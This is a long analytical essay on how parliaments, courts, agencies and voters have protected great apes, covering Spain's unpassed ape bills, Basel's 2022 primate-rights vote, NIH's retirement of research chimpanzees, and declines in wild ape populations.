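New Zealand's parliament was the first to legislate for apes. When it was replacing its animal welfare law in the late 1990s, the local branch of the Great Ape Project asked it to include three rights for apes: to live, not to suffer cruel or degrading treatment, and not to be used in harmful experiments. Parliament declined to create rights but accepted a limit on research.

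Under section 85 of the Animal Welfare Act 1999, nobody may use an ape in research, testing or teaching without approval from the head of the responsible ministry. That official may approve the work if it is in the best interests of the ape itself, or if it is in the interests of the ape's species and the likely harm to the ape does not outweigh the benefits. The second condition would let a researcher hurt one gorilla to help gorillas in general. The rights that campaigners wanted would have ruled this out.

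The Spanish philosopher Óscar Horta later objected to a similar loophole in his own country. Brull (2025) reports in *Comentario al futuro Anteproyecto de Ley de Grandes Simios* that Horta warned that people who talk of benefiting animals tend to think of the group, and so accept harm to individuals for the sake of the species.

The European Union's directive on research animals, adopted in September 2010, bans experiments on great apes in every member state, but it too has an exception. A government may provisionally allow experiments if it has good grounds to think them essential for preserving an ape species or for dealing with an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating disease in humans, and if no other species or method would work. The European Commission must then approve the measure or make the government withdraw it. No member state appears to have used the exception.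 Still, it shows the limit of the legislators' concern, since they kept the option of sacrificing apes in an emergency, which the Great Ape Project's declaration does not allow.

The directive's preamble justifies the ban by describing apes as the species closest to humans, with the most advanced social and behavioural skills. Laboratories may still use monkeys, under tighter conditions than for most animals. This writes into European law the preference for humanlike animals that Gary Francione complained about. European laboratories had already stopped using apes by 2010, and New Zealand's were not using them in 1999, so neither ban made anyone give up research that was under way.

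### Spain's resolution of 2008

Spain has discussed ape rights for longer than any other country, and its politicians have promised more. Francisco Garrido, a deputy, introduced a *proposición no de ley* in 2005 and 2006 asking the government to join the Great Ape Project. Unlike a bill, this kind of motion only urges the government to act.

The motion alarmed some Catholics. A May 2006 article in El Diario Vasco (2006) attacked it and dismissed the environment minister Cristina Narbona's assurance that it was only about preserving endangered species. If her description was right, the government was ready to support the project only as conservation, which hardly anybody opposes. The national parliament did not adopt Garrido's motion, but the parliament of the Balearic Islands adopted it in full in 2007. A regional parliament cannot change Spain's criminal law or sign its treaties, so the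 islands' vote was a declaration of support.

On 25 June 2008 the environment, agriculture and fisheries committee of Spain's lower house approved a new motion from a group of left-wing and Catalan parties. At the same session it approved motions about illegal fishing and the fishing industry's fuel costs. Congreso de los Diputados (2008) published the text, in which the committee urged the government to do four things:

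- Declare its support for the Great Ape Project within four months, and promote the project in the rest of the European Union.
- Bring Spanish law into line with the project's principles within a year of that declaration. This meant banning research that harmed apes without benefiting them, setting very strict conditions for keeping them, forbidding anyone to keep them for commerce or shows, and creating a more serious criminal offence for trading, illegally keeping or mistreating them.
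- Carry out the commitments Spain had made in the Kinshasa Declaration, an international agreement of 2005 on saving wild apes.
- Work in international bodies to protect apes from "mistreatment, slavery, torture, death and extinction".

The conservative Popular Party proposed deleting the first two points, citing "technical improvement". This would have removed everything that required domestic change and left only the international work. The governing Socialists proposed replacing the second point with a single sentence about adapting Spanish law, without a list of measures or a deadline. The committee kept the list and a deadline. According to Catholic News Agency (2008), Green and Socialist deputies drafted the final version without the Popular Party.

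Both supporters and opponents exaggerated the result. GAP Project's *Victory in Spain* (2008) announced that Spain's parliament was the first in the world to endorse principles that treat great apes as people. Catholic News Agency relayed a report that the parties had granted apes an "inalienable right". Even Brull, a legal scholar at the University of Girona, says the motion sought legal personality for apes so that anyone could act on their behalf. The motion's four points include no such request. The committee addressed rights only indirectly, by endorsing a project that demands them in its declaration.

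The most specific demand, a ban on experiments on apes, was also the easiest to meet. *Apes Deserve Human Rights, Spanish Leaders Say* (2008) reports that Pedro Pozas, who ran the Great Ape Project in Spain, called the vote historic but said he knew of no experiments on apes in the country. Even so, the government let both deadlines pass, which Brull blames on political neglect. Spain did ban these experiments, the main protection on the committee's list, in 2013, but it did so by royal decree to put the European directive into effect.

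### Fifteen years later, another deadline

In 2021 the Spanish parliament amended the civil code to recognise animals as sentient beings rather than things. Two years later it passed a general animal welfare law, this time placing a legal duty on the government instead of just making a request. The government had to present a bill on great apes within three months of the law taking effect on 29 September 2023.

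The government missed the deadline at the end of December. When Etna Estrems Fayos, an opposition deputy, asked why, ministers replied in Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2025) that Spain had held an early election in July 2023 and that a caretaker government may not introduce bills. This is a fair excuse for most of the three months, since parliament did not choose a prime minister until mid-November. It does not explain why the ministry took another eight months to open a consultation, or why the text was still a draft in June 2025.

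The consultation ran for two weeks in July 2024. *Consulta pública previa Anteproyecto de Ley de Grandes Simios* (Ministerio de Derechos Sociales, Consumo y Agenda 2030, 2024) argued that apes have all fifteen traits that the bioethicist Joseph Fletcher used to define human personhood, including self-awareness, a sense of the future and concern for others. It also cited apes' genetic closeness to humans and their "high degree of evolution". Although it made a case for personhood, it listed only protections among the law's aims. Brull thinks the emphasis on kinship is a mistake and quotes Martha Nussbaum's view that animals matter for what they are, not for how closely they are related to us.

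He also notes that officials had copied most of the aims from the 2008 motion, including the ban on experiments, which had already been law for eleven years. They left out the tougher criminal offence. The committee had wanted to keep apes out of every kind of show, but officials now objected only to shows that "undermine their dignity", which leaves room to argue that some do not.

Three primate rescue centres, several animal protection groups and the association of Iberian zoos and aquariums published responses. Zoos had the most at stake, because a strict law might stop them from breeding apes. In October 2025 the ministry announced that its law would be called the Jane Goodall Law, after the primatologist, who had died on 1 October. The government appears never to have sent the bill to parliament.

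### What the 2026 bill contained

The bill that did reach parliament came from Podemos, a left-wing party no longer in government. Ione Belarra, who had been the minister responsible for animal welfare when the 2023 law passed, signed it on 20 May 2026. The official bulletin published the text on 29 May as Congreso de los Diputados' *Proposición de Ley de grandes simios* (2026).

| Subject | Committee motion, 2008 | Ministry's aims, 2024 | Podemos bill, 2026 |
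|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Support for the Great Ape Project's principles | None | To live free in natural habitat, to suitable conditions if captive, and to freedom from torture |
| Research | None that harms apes without benefiting them | The same | Only non-invasive studies to improve captive apes' lives |
| Captivity | Very strict conditions, for conservation only | The same | No breeding; authorised centres may keep the apes they have and take in seized or transferred ones |
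| Commerce and shows | No keeping for commerce or any show | No commercial use or undignified shows | No sales, and no use in advertising or entertainment; zoos may still exhibit apes |
| Penalties | A more serious criminal offence | None | Fines of up to €200,000, and possible closure |

Podemos went further than the committee or the ministry. Article 4 of the bill lists rights that belong to apes by nature, but defines them as working "through prohibitions and obligations" that the law places on people and public bodies. Neither an ape nor a guardian could have gone to court to claim the ape's liberty, as AFADA did for Cecilia. But the bill would have let animal protection groups take part in proceedings against anyone accused of breaking the law, giving them a way to press officials who lost interest. It therefore lay somewhere between protection and a full legal right.

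The right to live free in a natural habitat would mostly have applied to apes not yet born. Most captive apes could not survive in the wild, so zoos would have kept the ones they had and could still have shown them to the public, as long as the animals could hide whenever they wanted. Zoos would also have had to give apes contraception and report on it regularly, so captivity would have ended as the animals died, which could take half a century for a young chimpanzee. Apes alive today would have benefited more from plainer clauses, such as free access to an outdoor area, a ban on splitting up social groups without good reason, and an inspection at least once a year.

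Some of the bill's drafting was careless. Using an ape in a commercial would have been a minor offence with a maximum fine of €10,000, which a large advertiser could treat as a production cost, though two such offences within three years would have counted as a serious one. In the preamble, Podemos wrote that Argentine courts in different jurisdictions had granted habeas corpus to great apes, but only Cecilia had obtained it. The party also claimed that passing the bill would fulfil the 2023 order, although that order was addressed to the government.

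The Podemos bill, however, named all seven species of great ape, which closed a gap that few people seem to have noticed. The 2013 decree, as Brull quotes it, follows an older classification and names one species of gorilla and one of orangutan. Read literally, it does not cover eastern gorillas or the orangutans of Sumatra.

### After the election

As far as the published record shows, parliament never voted on the bill. A royal decree published on 6 October dissolved both houses and called an election for 29 November (Feito Iglesias, *Disolución de las Cortes*, 2026). Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counts 89 government bills and 220 others that lapsed with the dissolution, which parliament will debate only if somebody reintroduces them. Qué!'s *El adelanto electoral del 29N tumba la agenda verde* (2026) lists the great apes law among the lapsed bills. Some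 websites have wrongly reported that Spain passed it.

The Popular Party won the election and has an absolute majority together with Vox, a party further to the right (Europa Press, *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox*, 2026). Podemos won only two seats, both on lists it shared with other parties (Gil Grande, *Montero abandona la política tras no lograr escaño*, 2026). Republican Left of Catalonia, which belonged to the group behind the 2008 motion, improved its result and could still introduce a new bill, but it would need votes from parties that have shown little interest.

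The next government will inherit an obligation to present an ape bill, because the 2023 law that requires one remains in force after the election. However, the last government ignored that requirement for nearly three years without penalty, and in 2008 the Popular Party tried to remove the commitments the requirement builds on.

### What the unkept promises show

The 2008 vote kept great apes on the political agenda, though it may have been partly for show. Deputies pleased some campaigners and got into newspapers around the world without giving anything up. But there were always a few politicians who cared enough to return to the subject. Sixteen years later, after parliament had made an ape bill compulsory, civil servants took the committee's list out of the archive and used it as the outline of a law.

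Hardly any deputy in Spain had to choose between apes and something valuable, because nobody there was experimenting on apes and few businesses depended on them. According to the cost view, the powerful should be generous when they have so little to give up. The deputies voiced support, but the work of drafting a bill, arguing with zoos and finding parliamentary time was enough to stop them. They seem to have been held back more by indifference than by anything they would have had to sacrifice.

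The cost view could include a minister's time, but then cost would explain almost any failure to act. A better explanation is that governments act on moral concern only when somebody can punish them for neglecting it. British governments that did too little against slavery risked losing the votes of religious Dissenters, while a Spanish government that missed a deadline on apes risked only a written question from one deputy.

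People can accept this criticism without thinking that apes should have rights. Carl Cohen's standard and Singer's both imply that a parliament that recognised a duty in 2008 and had still not legislated for it in 2026 was slow to do what it had said was right.

### The vote in Basel

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt put primate rights to its voters. In 2017 the animal advocacy group Sentience Politics submitted more than 3,000 signatures for an amendment to the cantonal constitution that would have guaranteed non-human primates a right to life and to physical and mental integrity. The amendment left out the right to liberty that the Great Ape Project wanted, but it covered far more animals, since there are hundreds of primate species, from gorillas to mouse lemurs.

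The cantonal parliament declared the initiative invalid in January 2018, so the first dispute was over whether it could go to a vote. The canton's constitutional court overruled the parliament a year later, and Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld that ruling in September 2020. It reasoned that cantons may guarantee more rights than the national constitution does. It accepted that rights for animals were unusual, but found that the initiative did not threaten the distinction between animal and human rights.

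They also explained that the amendment would do little directly, because it would bind only the canton and its public bodies, which kept no primates. Private owners, including Basel's zoo and drug companies, would not have to obey it, although it might affect them indirectly if the canton later changed its laws or policies.

Campaigners said that existing law let people weigh a primate's life and suffering against human interests, and that human interests often prevailed. A constitutional right would have made the primate's basic interests harder to override. Opponents, including the cantonal government, replied that Swiss animal welfare law was already strict and that fundamental rights were meant for people. The zoo also objected that a right to life could make it harder to put down a suffering animal, if the rule ever applied to the zoo.

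On 13 February 2022, about 75% of voters said no.

The Basel vote is the clearest measure of what a public will grant apes when its decision has legal force, and is hard to reconcile with the Michigan poll in which most respondents backed personhood for chimpanzees. The places and questions differ, but the Basel voters had an official booklet, months of debate and the power to change their constitution.

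It is also a problem for the simplest version of the cost view. The amendment would have required almost nothing of anyone in the short run, yet voters rejected it by three to one. Perhaps they were thinking further ahead, since pharmaceuticals are the city's main industry, monkeys are important to drug testing, and the canton might eventually have felt obliged to act against research on them. On the same day, about 79% of voters across Switzerland rejected a ban on all animal and human experiments, which would have cut the country off from new medicines. Together, the results suggest that many people did not want to take even a first step toward restricting animal research.

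Campaigners might have done better with an amendment that covered only apes. Studies of how people rank animals suggest this, and the drug companies' monkeys would not have been part of the argument. But nobody has yet put that narrower question to a vote, so it remains a guess. Argument also failed to persuade most voters in the five years between the signatures and the ballot, though Singer's theory is about change over generations. The amendment was heavily defeated, even if the quarter of voters who supported constitutional rights for monkeys was more than anyone would have expected in 1993.

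### Laws that close the door in advance

A few American states have instead ruled out legal personhood for animals, though no court had granted it. Idaho's legislature passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". North Dakota changed its legal definition of a person in 2023 to exclude much the same things. In 2024, Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants, the weather, objects in space or any animal other than a human.

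The legislators were probably not thinking mainly about apes. The lists read like a response to campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes, with software added as a precaution. They group chimpanzees with lakes, even though only chimpanzees can suffer, so they do not reflect any judgement about apes in particular. Companies remain legal persons in all three states.

The laws leave cruelty statutes unchanged, so apes in these three states have lost no existing protection, but they have lost the possibility of winning legal personhood in court. New York's judges left that question to legislators, and in these states the legislators have decided it. No lawyer was pressing a chimpanzee's claim there and no ape was close to winning a case, so the laws spared nobody any burden. Fear of where a first concession might lead explains them better than the burden of any concession that someone had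 requested.

A later legislature could repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote. Until then, an Idaho judge who shared Eugene Fahey's doubts could grant a chimpanzee a hearing only by finding that the state or federal constitution overrides the statute.

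## How much people have given up for apes: laboratories and forests

Spain's deputies and Basel's voters made decisions about apes that hardly anyone near them was using. The United States is a better test of what people will give up for apes, because its laboratories held hundreds of chimpanzees when campaigners asked them to stop using the animals. Tropical forests are a harder test, since people can farm, log or mine the land where wild apes live.

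### How laboratories lost interest in chimpanzees

American researchers used chimpanzees to study hepatitis and develop vaccines, and the space programme launched a chimpanzee a few months before its first astronaut. In the 1980s laboratories bred hundreds more for research on HIV. The chimpanzees proved poor models of AIDS, because hardly any of those infected became ill. AIDS studies on chimpanzees fell from almost 30 in 1998 to four in 2005.

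That left laboratories with animals that few scientists wanted and that could live for another forty years. In 2000 Congress passed the CHIMP Act, which set up a federal sanctuary system for them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, chose a nonprofit called Chimp Haven to build the sanctuary in Louisiana. NIH agreed to pay about $19 million over ten years, and Chimp Haven agreed to pay about $4 million.

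NIH also stopped breeding chimpanzees. NIH's NCRR announced that it did not have the money to support breeding, but a later summary (NIH 2018) presented the 2007 breeding moratorium as a response to disagreement over whether using chimpanzees was justified. The financial explanation is probably closer to the truth, because NCRR did not mention a moral motive even though one would have been more flattering.

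The Washington Guardian (2013) reported that taxpayers paid $11.6 million to support 713 chimpanzees in 2011 and $12.4 million to support 40 fewer the next year. A study by campaigners, led by Capaldo, found that chimpanzee researchers and their facilities received roughly $30 million in federal money in 2009, and that care in a laboratory could cost up to 54% more than in a sanctuary. The two sources' totals measure different things, but all are tiny compared with NIH's budget of about $30 billion a year at the time.

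### The Institute of Medicine's test

In 2010 NIH planned to send nearly 200 chimpanzees from Alamogordo, on an air force base in New Mexico, to a Texas laboratory where researchers could use them again. Nobody had experimented on them for about nine years. Jane Goodall, animal welfare groups and the state's governor objected, and three senators asked for an independent study. NIH then commissioned one from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. The study might not have happened without the campaigners, though they did not write its conclusions.

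The Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) concluded that most current biomedical use of chimpanzees was unnecessary, though it warned that a new disease might make them necessary again. It set three conditions for any future biomedical experiment:

- No other suitable model exists, whether cells in a dish or another animal.
- Researchers could not ethically do the experiment on people.
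- Giving it up would significantly slow or prevent important progress against a life-threatening or debilitating condition.

The Institute of Medicine set separate criteria for behavioural research. According to Neuroscience News' *IOM Report Recommends Stringent Limits On Use Of Chimpanzees*, researchers could study only animals that cooperated, and had to minimise pain and distress. In both kinds of research, the animals had to live in suitable physical and social surroundings.

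These conditions gave chimpanzees no right to refuse. If an important vaccine had depended on infecting them, the committee would have allowed it. But its chairman, the bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn, said that because chimpanzees are so closely related to humans, research on them had to be valuable enough to outweigh the moral objections to it. The committee therefore decided on ethical grounds how strong the scientific case had to be, and few projects could meet that standard because there were substitutes for chimpanzees.

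Few projects were at stake, since only 53 of the roughly 94,000 that NIH was funding in 2011 used chimpanzees. The committee's members disagreed most about a vaccine to prevent hepatitis C, which infects chimpanzees but not the usual laboratory animals. They split evenly over whether developing the vaccine still required chimpanzees, so giving up chimpanzee research carried some risk to human patients.

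### The decisions of 2013 and 2015

In June 2013 NIH accepted nearly all of the committee's recommendations. It decided to retire most of its chimpanzees but keep up to 50 in case researchers needed them.

The next restriction came from wildlife law. The Fish and Wildlife Service had long classed wild chimpanzees as endangered but captive ones only as threatened, with an exemption that let laboratories keep experimenting on them. Campaigners petitioned to end this distinction in 2010, and in June 2015 the agency listed all chimpanzees as endangered. From that September, any experiment that would harm a captive chimpanzee needed a permit, which the agency would grant only for work that helped the species.

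The listing also covered privately owned chimpanzees, which NIH could not retire. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Biomedical Research Chimps Say Goodbye to Labs, Hello to Freedom* credits both the listing and NIH's withdrawal for the release of nine females from a Louisiana research centre. They went to Project Chimps, the sanctuary that later took in Hercules and Leo.

In November 2015, NIH director Francis Collins announced that the reserve of 50 chimpanzees would retire too (Hall and Bale, 2015, *Government Research Chimps Set to Retire*). By then, almost no need remained for experiments on chimpanzees, according to *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* (Prada, 2026). Christian Abee, who ran the Keeling Center, a large chimpanzee facility in Bastrop, Texas, called the decision "a very unfortunate thing" in an interview with The Texas Tribune.

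The new rules did set back one research programme. Peter Walsh, a primatologist, was testing an oral Ebola vaccine on captive chimpanzees so that conservationists could one day give it to wild apes, thousands of which have died from the virus. In 2017 he and his colleagues reported that the rules had cut the trial short, and argued that protecting captive chimpanzees would harm wild ones. The rules had an exception for research that helps the species, but few laboratories would keep chimpanzees just for that.

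The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 561 chimpanzees that NIH owned or supported in January 2016, 179 of them at the Chimp Haven sanctuary. GAO noted that retirement still allowed scientists to observe any of them and study their behaviour, even in the sanctuary. NIH's average cost of care at its four facilities ranged from $41 to $61 per animal per day.

### Old chimpanzees and a slow promise

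NIH expected to finish moving its chimpanzees by autumn 2026, the Associated Press reported (McConnaughey, 2016). But in October 2019 NIH announced that 44 of those at Alamogordo would never leave, because they were too frail. Some had diabetes or heart disease, one had lost a leg, and others had close bonds with animals that could not travel. More than 150,000 people wrote to NIH to object, according to Block (2023), the head of the Humane Society of the United States. NIH did not reverse its decision, so her organisation and others sued in January 2021.

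The case depended on how to read the CHIMP Act, which says that all surplus chimpanzees owned by the government "shall be accepted into the sanctuary system". NIH argued that this required the sanctuary to take any chimpanzees NIH offered, but did not require NIH to offer them all. Judge Lydia Griggsby rejected this reading on 13 December 2022 in *Humane Society of the United States v. National Institutes of Health* (Animal Legal & Historical Center, 2022). She pointed out that Congress had written "all" and "shall" for government chimpanzees but "may" for privately owned ones. Senators had also expected old and infected chimpanzees to retire to the sanctuary, so frailty could not be a reason to exclude them.

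The campaigners won without arguing that chimpanzees are persons. The judge allowed them to sue, as organisations and individuals, to enforce a duty that Congress had placed on an agency. This is a better result than habeas corpus has produced in any American court, but it did not get any chimpanzees moved. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Status of Alamogordo chimps remains tenuous*, Griggsby declined a year later to order transfers as space became available, because nobody knew when that would be, and also declined to keep supervising the case. NIH dropped its appeal in March 2024, according to the Humane World Action Fund (2024), but it had no plans to move any chimpanzees.

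NIH changed course that autumn because of a staffing problem. The contractor at Alamogordo had warned that many of the chimpanzees' carers would retire by July 2025, and NIH doubted it could replace them at such a remote site, according to ABC News' *Retired research chimps to be moved from New Mexico*. Over the following months, 21 chimpanzees reached Chimp Haven. Michigan Public's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025) reports that another, Patricia, died during the transfer, probably from the anaesthetic. Her death shows that NIH's worry about moving frail animals was reasonable, but half of the 44 had died before anyone tried to move them.

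NIH was paying more to keep the chimpanzees at Alamogordo than it would have paid at Chimp Haven, so money does not explain the delay. In 2023 a chimpanzee cost $129 a day at Alamogordo and $52 at Chimp Haven. Species Unite's *Tragic Deaths of Five Alamogordo Chimps Revealed* gives figures of $229.90 and $76.35 from NIH's next report. At the later rates, moving 21 animals would save about $1.2 million a year, though frail animals may cost more than Chimp Haven's average. NIH lacked space at the sanctuary and was cautious about the journey, and perhaps nobody at the agency treated the move as urgent.

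On 18 November 2026 NIH announced that it would also move its chimpanzees at the Keeling Center to the sanctuary, where all the others it owns already live. Newsroom America's *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees from Texas Center* (2026) reports that the transfers should begin in early 2027 and that NIH cited its obligations under the CHIMP Act. Prada puts the number at 33, whereas the Lwiro Primate Fund's *Last Federal Research Chimpanzees Headed to Sanctuary* says 34. Griggsby ruled only on the Alamogordo chimpanzees, though some accounts treat her ruling and NIH's decision as one. Her reading of the word "all" would plainly apply to the Keeling chimpanzees too, and it may have influenced NIH.

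The move will not take every chimpanzee out of laboratories. More than a hundred without federal support were still living in research institutions when National Geographic's *What do we owe former lab chimps?* appeared. The article cites Chimp Haven's estimate that looking after a captive chimpanzee costs $17,000 a year.

Americans have paid to keep chimpanzees that are no longer any use to them. Killing them would have been cheaper, and laboratories do kill most animals they have finished with, but the CHIMP Act forbids it unless death is in the animal's own interest. Keeping 290 chimpanzees at Chimp Haven, at $52 each per day, costs about $5.5 million a year. This is a real sacrifice for the apes' sake, though it is only about 0.01% of what NIH now spends.

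### Monkeys took over the work

Some of the substitutes that made chimpanzees unnecessary in research were other animals. Faunalytics' *Chimpanzees In Biomedical And Behavioral Research* quotes the Institute of Medicine explaining that it relied on advances in alternatives, "such as studies using other non-human primates". Monkeys therefore probably took on some of the risk and pain that chimpanzees escaped.

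American laboratories reported to the Department of Agriculture that they used about 68,000 primates in 2019, nearly all of them monkeys. This is almost a hundred times the number of chimpanzees that taxpayers were supporting in 2011. Monkeys are smaller than chimpanzees, cheaper to keep and quicker to breed. Drug companies also rely on them to test antibody medicines, because many of these drugs attach to targets found in humans and monkeys but not in mice. Researchers tested COVID-19 vaccines on macaques.

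In the last two years federal agencies have started to reduce this work. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out its animal testing requirements for antibody drugs and some other drugs. In December it proposed letting companies shorten or skip long toxicity studies in monkeys for many antibodies. NIH set up an office in 2025 to promote methods that do not use animals. In November 2025 the journal Science reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would end its own monkey research, which involved about 200 macaques.

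Cost played an obvious part. Monkeys had become scarce and expensive after China stopped exporting them in 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration said its plan would lower the cost of developing drugs. The agency also cited better methods, including computer models and miniature organs grown from human cells. When NIH announced the last chimpanzee transfers in November 2026, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine called on federal leaders to give monkeys "the same chance" (*NIH Will Move the Last Chimpanzees Used in Experiments to Sanctuary*, 2026).

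Comparing chimpanzees with monkeys cannot settle whether resemblance to humans or usefulness better explains which animals people protect. Gary Francione could say that monkeys were left out because they resemble humans less, but monkeys are also more useful, so people would have to give up more to protect them. The timing is more informative. Chimpanzees resembled humans just as closely in the 1980s, when laboratories were breeding them for HIV research, as in 2015. Between those dates, the changes were mainly in how useful chimpanzees were and how much people knew about their minds. Resemblance may explain why chimpanzees were protected ahead of monkeys, but it can't explain the timing.

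### How many apes are left in the wild

Hardly anyone counts wild apes directly. Most apes build a new nest every night, so surveyors walk straight lines through the forest and count the nests they can see. They then estimate the density of apes with a formula:

density = nests counted ÷ (area searched × share of apes that build nests × nests built per ape per day × days a nest lasts)

The number of days a nest lasts is the weak point, because nests rot faster in some forests than in others. If nests last 250 days and surveyors assume 200, they will overestimate the population by a quarter. Researchers then use maps of forest, roads and villages to estimate numbers in places that nobody has surveyed.

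The figures below come mainly from assessments for the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of threatened species, and from the surveys they draw on. Many are several years old. The mountain gorilla, a subspecies of the eastern gorilla, has its own row because its history is so different.

| Great ape | Wild population | Basis | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western gorilla | About 316,000 | Nest surveys and a habitat model | Falling by about 2.7% a year |
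| Eastern lowland gorilla | About 6,800 | Nest surveys, with gaps because of war | Down from about 16,900 in the 1990s |
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 | Near-complete counts from 2015 to 2018, using DNA from dung | Rising |
| Chimpanzee | Roughly 170,000 to 300,000 | Regional estimates added together, some of them old | Falling, by about 80% in West Africa between 1990 and 2014 |
| Bonobo | At least 15,000 to 20,000 | Surveys of less than a third of the range | Probably falling |
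| Bornean orangutan | Roughly 57,000 to 105,000 | Nest surveys and models that disagree | Falling |
| Sumatran orangutan | About 14,000 | Nest surveys and a habitat model | Falling |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Fewer than 800 | Nest surveys of one small area of Sumatra | Falling |

People hunt gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos for meat, and Ebola has killed many gorillas and chimpanzees. Farms, mines and logging roads break up the forest and make hunting easier. In western central Africa, about 80% of gorillas and chimpanzees live outside protected areas, so it matters a great deal how logging companies run their concessions.

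### Borneo's orangutans

In 2018 Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in the journal Current Biology that Borneo lost about 148,500 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, or more than 9,000 a year. They combined 36,555 nest sightings with maps of how the land had changed. The total is the difference between two modelled populations, each with a wide margin of error, so it could be wrong by tens of thousands, but there is no doubt that the population fell.

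Orangutan numbers fell fastest where companies had cleared forest for oil palm, timber plantations or mines. But most of the lost orangutans had lived in forest that was still standing, because most orangutans live there. Voigt and her colleagues concluded that people must have killed many of them, for food or because the animals raided crops. They predicted that forest clearance alone would reduce the population by another 45,000 by 2050.

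A newer survey of Sabah, a Malaysian state on the island, is more encouraging. In 2019 Donna Simon and colleagues estimated that about 9,600 orangutans lived there. Numbers had been stable for about fifteen years in large, well-managed forests, even where companies had logged selectively, but had fallen by up to about 30% in some forest fragments surrounded by oil palm. So protecting orangutans need not mean giving up all income from the forests they live in.

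In 2022 Truly Santika and colleagues estimated that governments, charities and companies had spent more than $1 billion on orangutan conservation between 2000 and 2019. Protecting habitat, patrolling and public education did the most to maintain orangutan numbers, which would probably have fallen further without the money. But the spending averaged about $50 million a year, far less than the tens of billions of dollars that Indonesia and Malaysia earn from palm oil each year. Most of the conservation spending did not require anybody to give up a plantation.

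### Gorillas that pay for their forest

Mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest, one in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and the other around Bwindi in Uganda. In 1981 researchers counted about 250 in the Virungas. By 2016 the count there had risen to 604, and a 2018 count around Bwindi found 459. That same year, the IUCN moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered" on its Red List.

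In the late 1960s Rwanda gave a large part of its gorilla park to farmers growing pyrethrum, a daisy used to make insecticide. Ten years later officials proposed clearing more of the park for cattle. Two American researchers, Amy Vedder and Bill Weber, helped start a tourism programme in 1979 to show that the forest could earn more with gorillas in it. The cattle scheme did not go ahead.

A foreign visitor to Rwanda now pays $1,500 for an hour with a gorilla family, and the government gives 10% of its park revenue to neighbouring communities. It also plans to enlarge the park by nearly a quarter, which would mean moving several thousand farming households. People would be giving up good farmland for apes, which looks like the sacrifice that Kaufmann and Pape's test calls for. But the government expects more gorillas to bring in more tourists, and the households that move may not be the ones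 that profit.

The gorillas also need expensive protection. Martha Robbins and colleagues called it "extreme conservation" in 2011, after comparing groups of Virunga gorillas over four decades. Groups that were used to people and had daily guards and veterinary care grew by about 4% a year, while the other groups shrank by a little under 1%. Tourists pay for much of this work and donors abroad for some of the rest, but rangers take most of the danger, and more than 200 have died in the Congolese park alone.

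The people who lost the most had no say. When Uganda created its gorilla parks in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived by hunting and gathering in those forests, and gave most of them no land in return. Their loss shows that the government could force them to give up their land, not that they valued gorillas.

### Those who campaign and those who pay

Laboratories are a better test of the two views than forests are. When campaigners argued with NIH, they were trying to persuade the same agency that would have to change. But few people who sign petitions for orangutans own land in Borneo, and a farmer who clears forest there may never have heard the campaigners' argument. The decline of wild apes is therefore weak evidence that people ignore good reasons after hearing them.

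Poverty also complicates the comparison. Losing a field to a gorilla is a disaster for a family that lives on what it grows, whereas $5.5 million a year for chimpanzees is a tiny part of the American government's budget. A fairer test is whether rich countries accept losses themselves, by paying more for products that don't destroy forest or by compensating those who leave it standing. In 2023 the European Union passed a law to keep palm oil and other goods grown on newly cleared land out of its market, then postponed it at least twice after companies and exporting countries complained. Apes were only a small part of the reason for the law, but the delays fit the prediction that governments hesitate when good intentions start to cost their own businesses money.

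The cost view correctly predicts the order of events in laboratories. New Zealand and the European Union banned experiments on apes when nobody there was doing any, while the United States, which used more chimpanzees than any other country, stopped only after researchers had found substitutes. The cost view also predicts that protection will be weakest where it competes with farming and mining. Buchanan and Powell's claim that richer, safer societies act first fits the evidence less well. The United States is rich but was among the last countries to stop experimenting on apes. War contributed to the sharp decline of eastern lowland gorillas, as their claim would suggest, but mountain gorillas in the Virungas increased through years of war and genocide.

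Even in the laboratories, cost doesn't decide everything. Nobody gains materially from keeping an arthritic chimpanzee alive for twenty years, yet the law that requires it has been in force since 2000. Cost also doesn't explain NIH's delay in moving the chimpanzees at Alamogordo, since moving them would probably have saved money.

Singer's prediction that reversals should be rare has held so far. The Institute of Medicine had said that chimpanzees might be needed for research if a new disease emerged, but American laboratories did not go back to infecting them when Covid-19 spread in 2020. This was a weak test because the laboratories could use monkeys instead. The evidence from laboratories and forests does not support his prediction that people will sometimes accept large sacrifices. No government is known to have closed a productive ape laboratory that had no substitute, or to have protected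 forest that could have become valuable farmland for the sake of apes alone, without expecting some income from it.

The moderate version fits best: moral argument determines what people try to change, and how much they would have to give up determines when they succeed. But campaigners can also reduce how much people have to give up. Vedder and Weber cared about gorillas first and then looked for a way to make them worth more alive. Scientists who dislike experimenting on animals have a similar reason to develop alternatives. So if a reform requires little sacrifice by the time it happens, that may be partly because of people who wanted it when it required more.

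## What the human record says about other powerful agents

No other species is known to have held as much power over the rest as humans do, so nobody can check how often dominant agents behave as humans have behaved towards apes. How far the human record supports a general claim about powerful agents depends on the claim.

The most modest claim is that some members of a dominant group come to care about beings they could ignore. This is certainly true of humans. Steven Wise, for example, spent decades working for animals that could not pay or thank him.

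The record is mixed on the stronger claim that a powerful group's institutions follow the members who care about outsiders. New Zealand and the European Union restricted experiments on apes, and an Argentine judge sent a chimpanzee to a sanctuary, but American courts and Basel's voters refused to grant apes rights.

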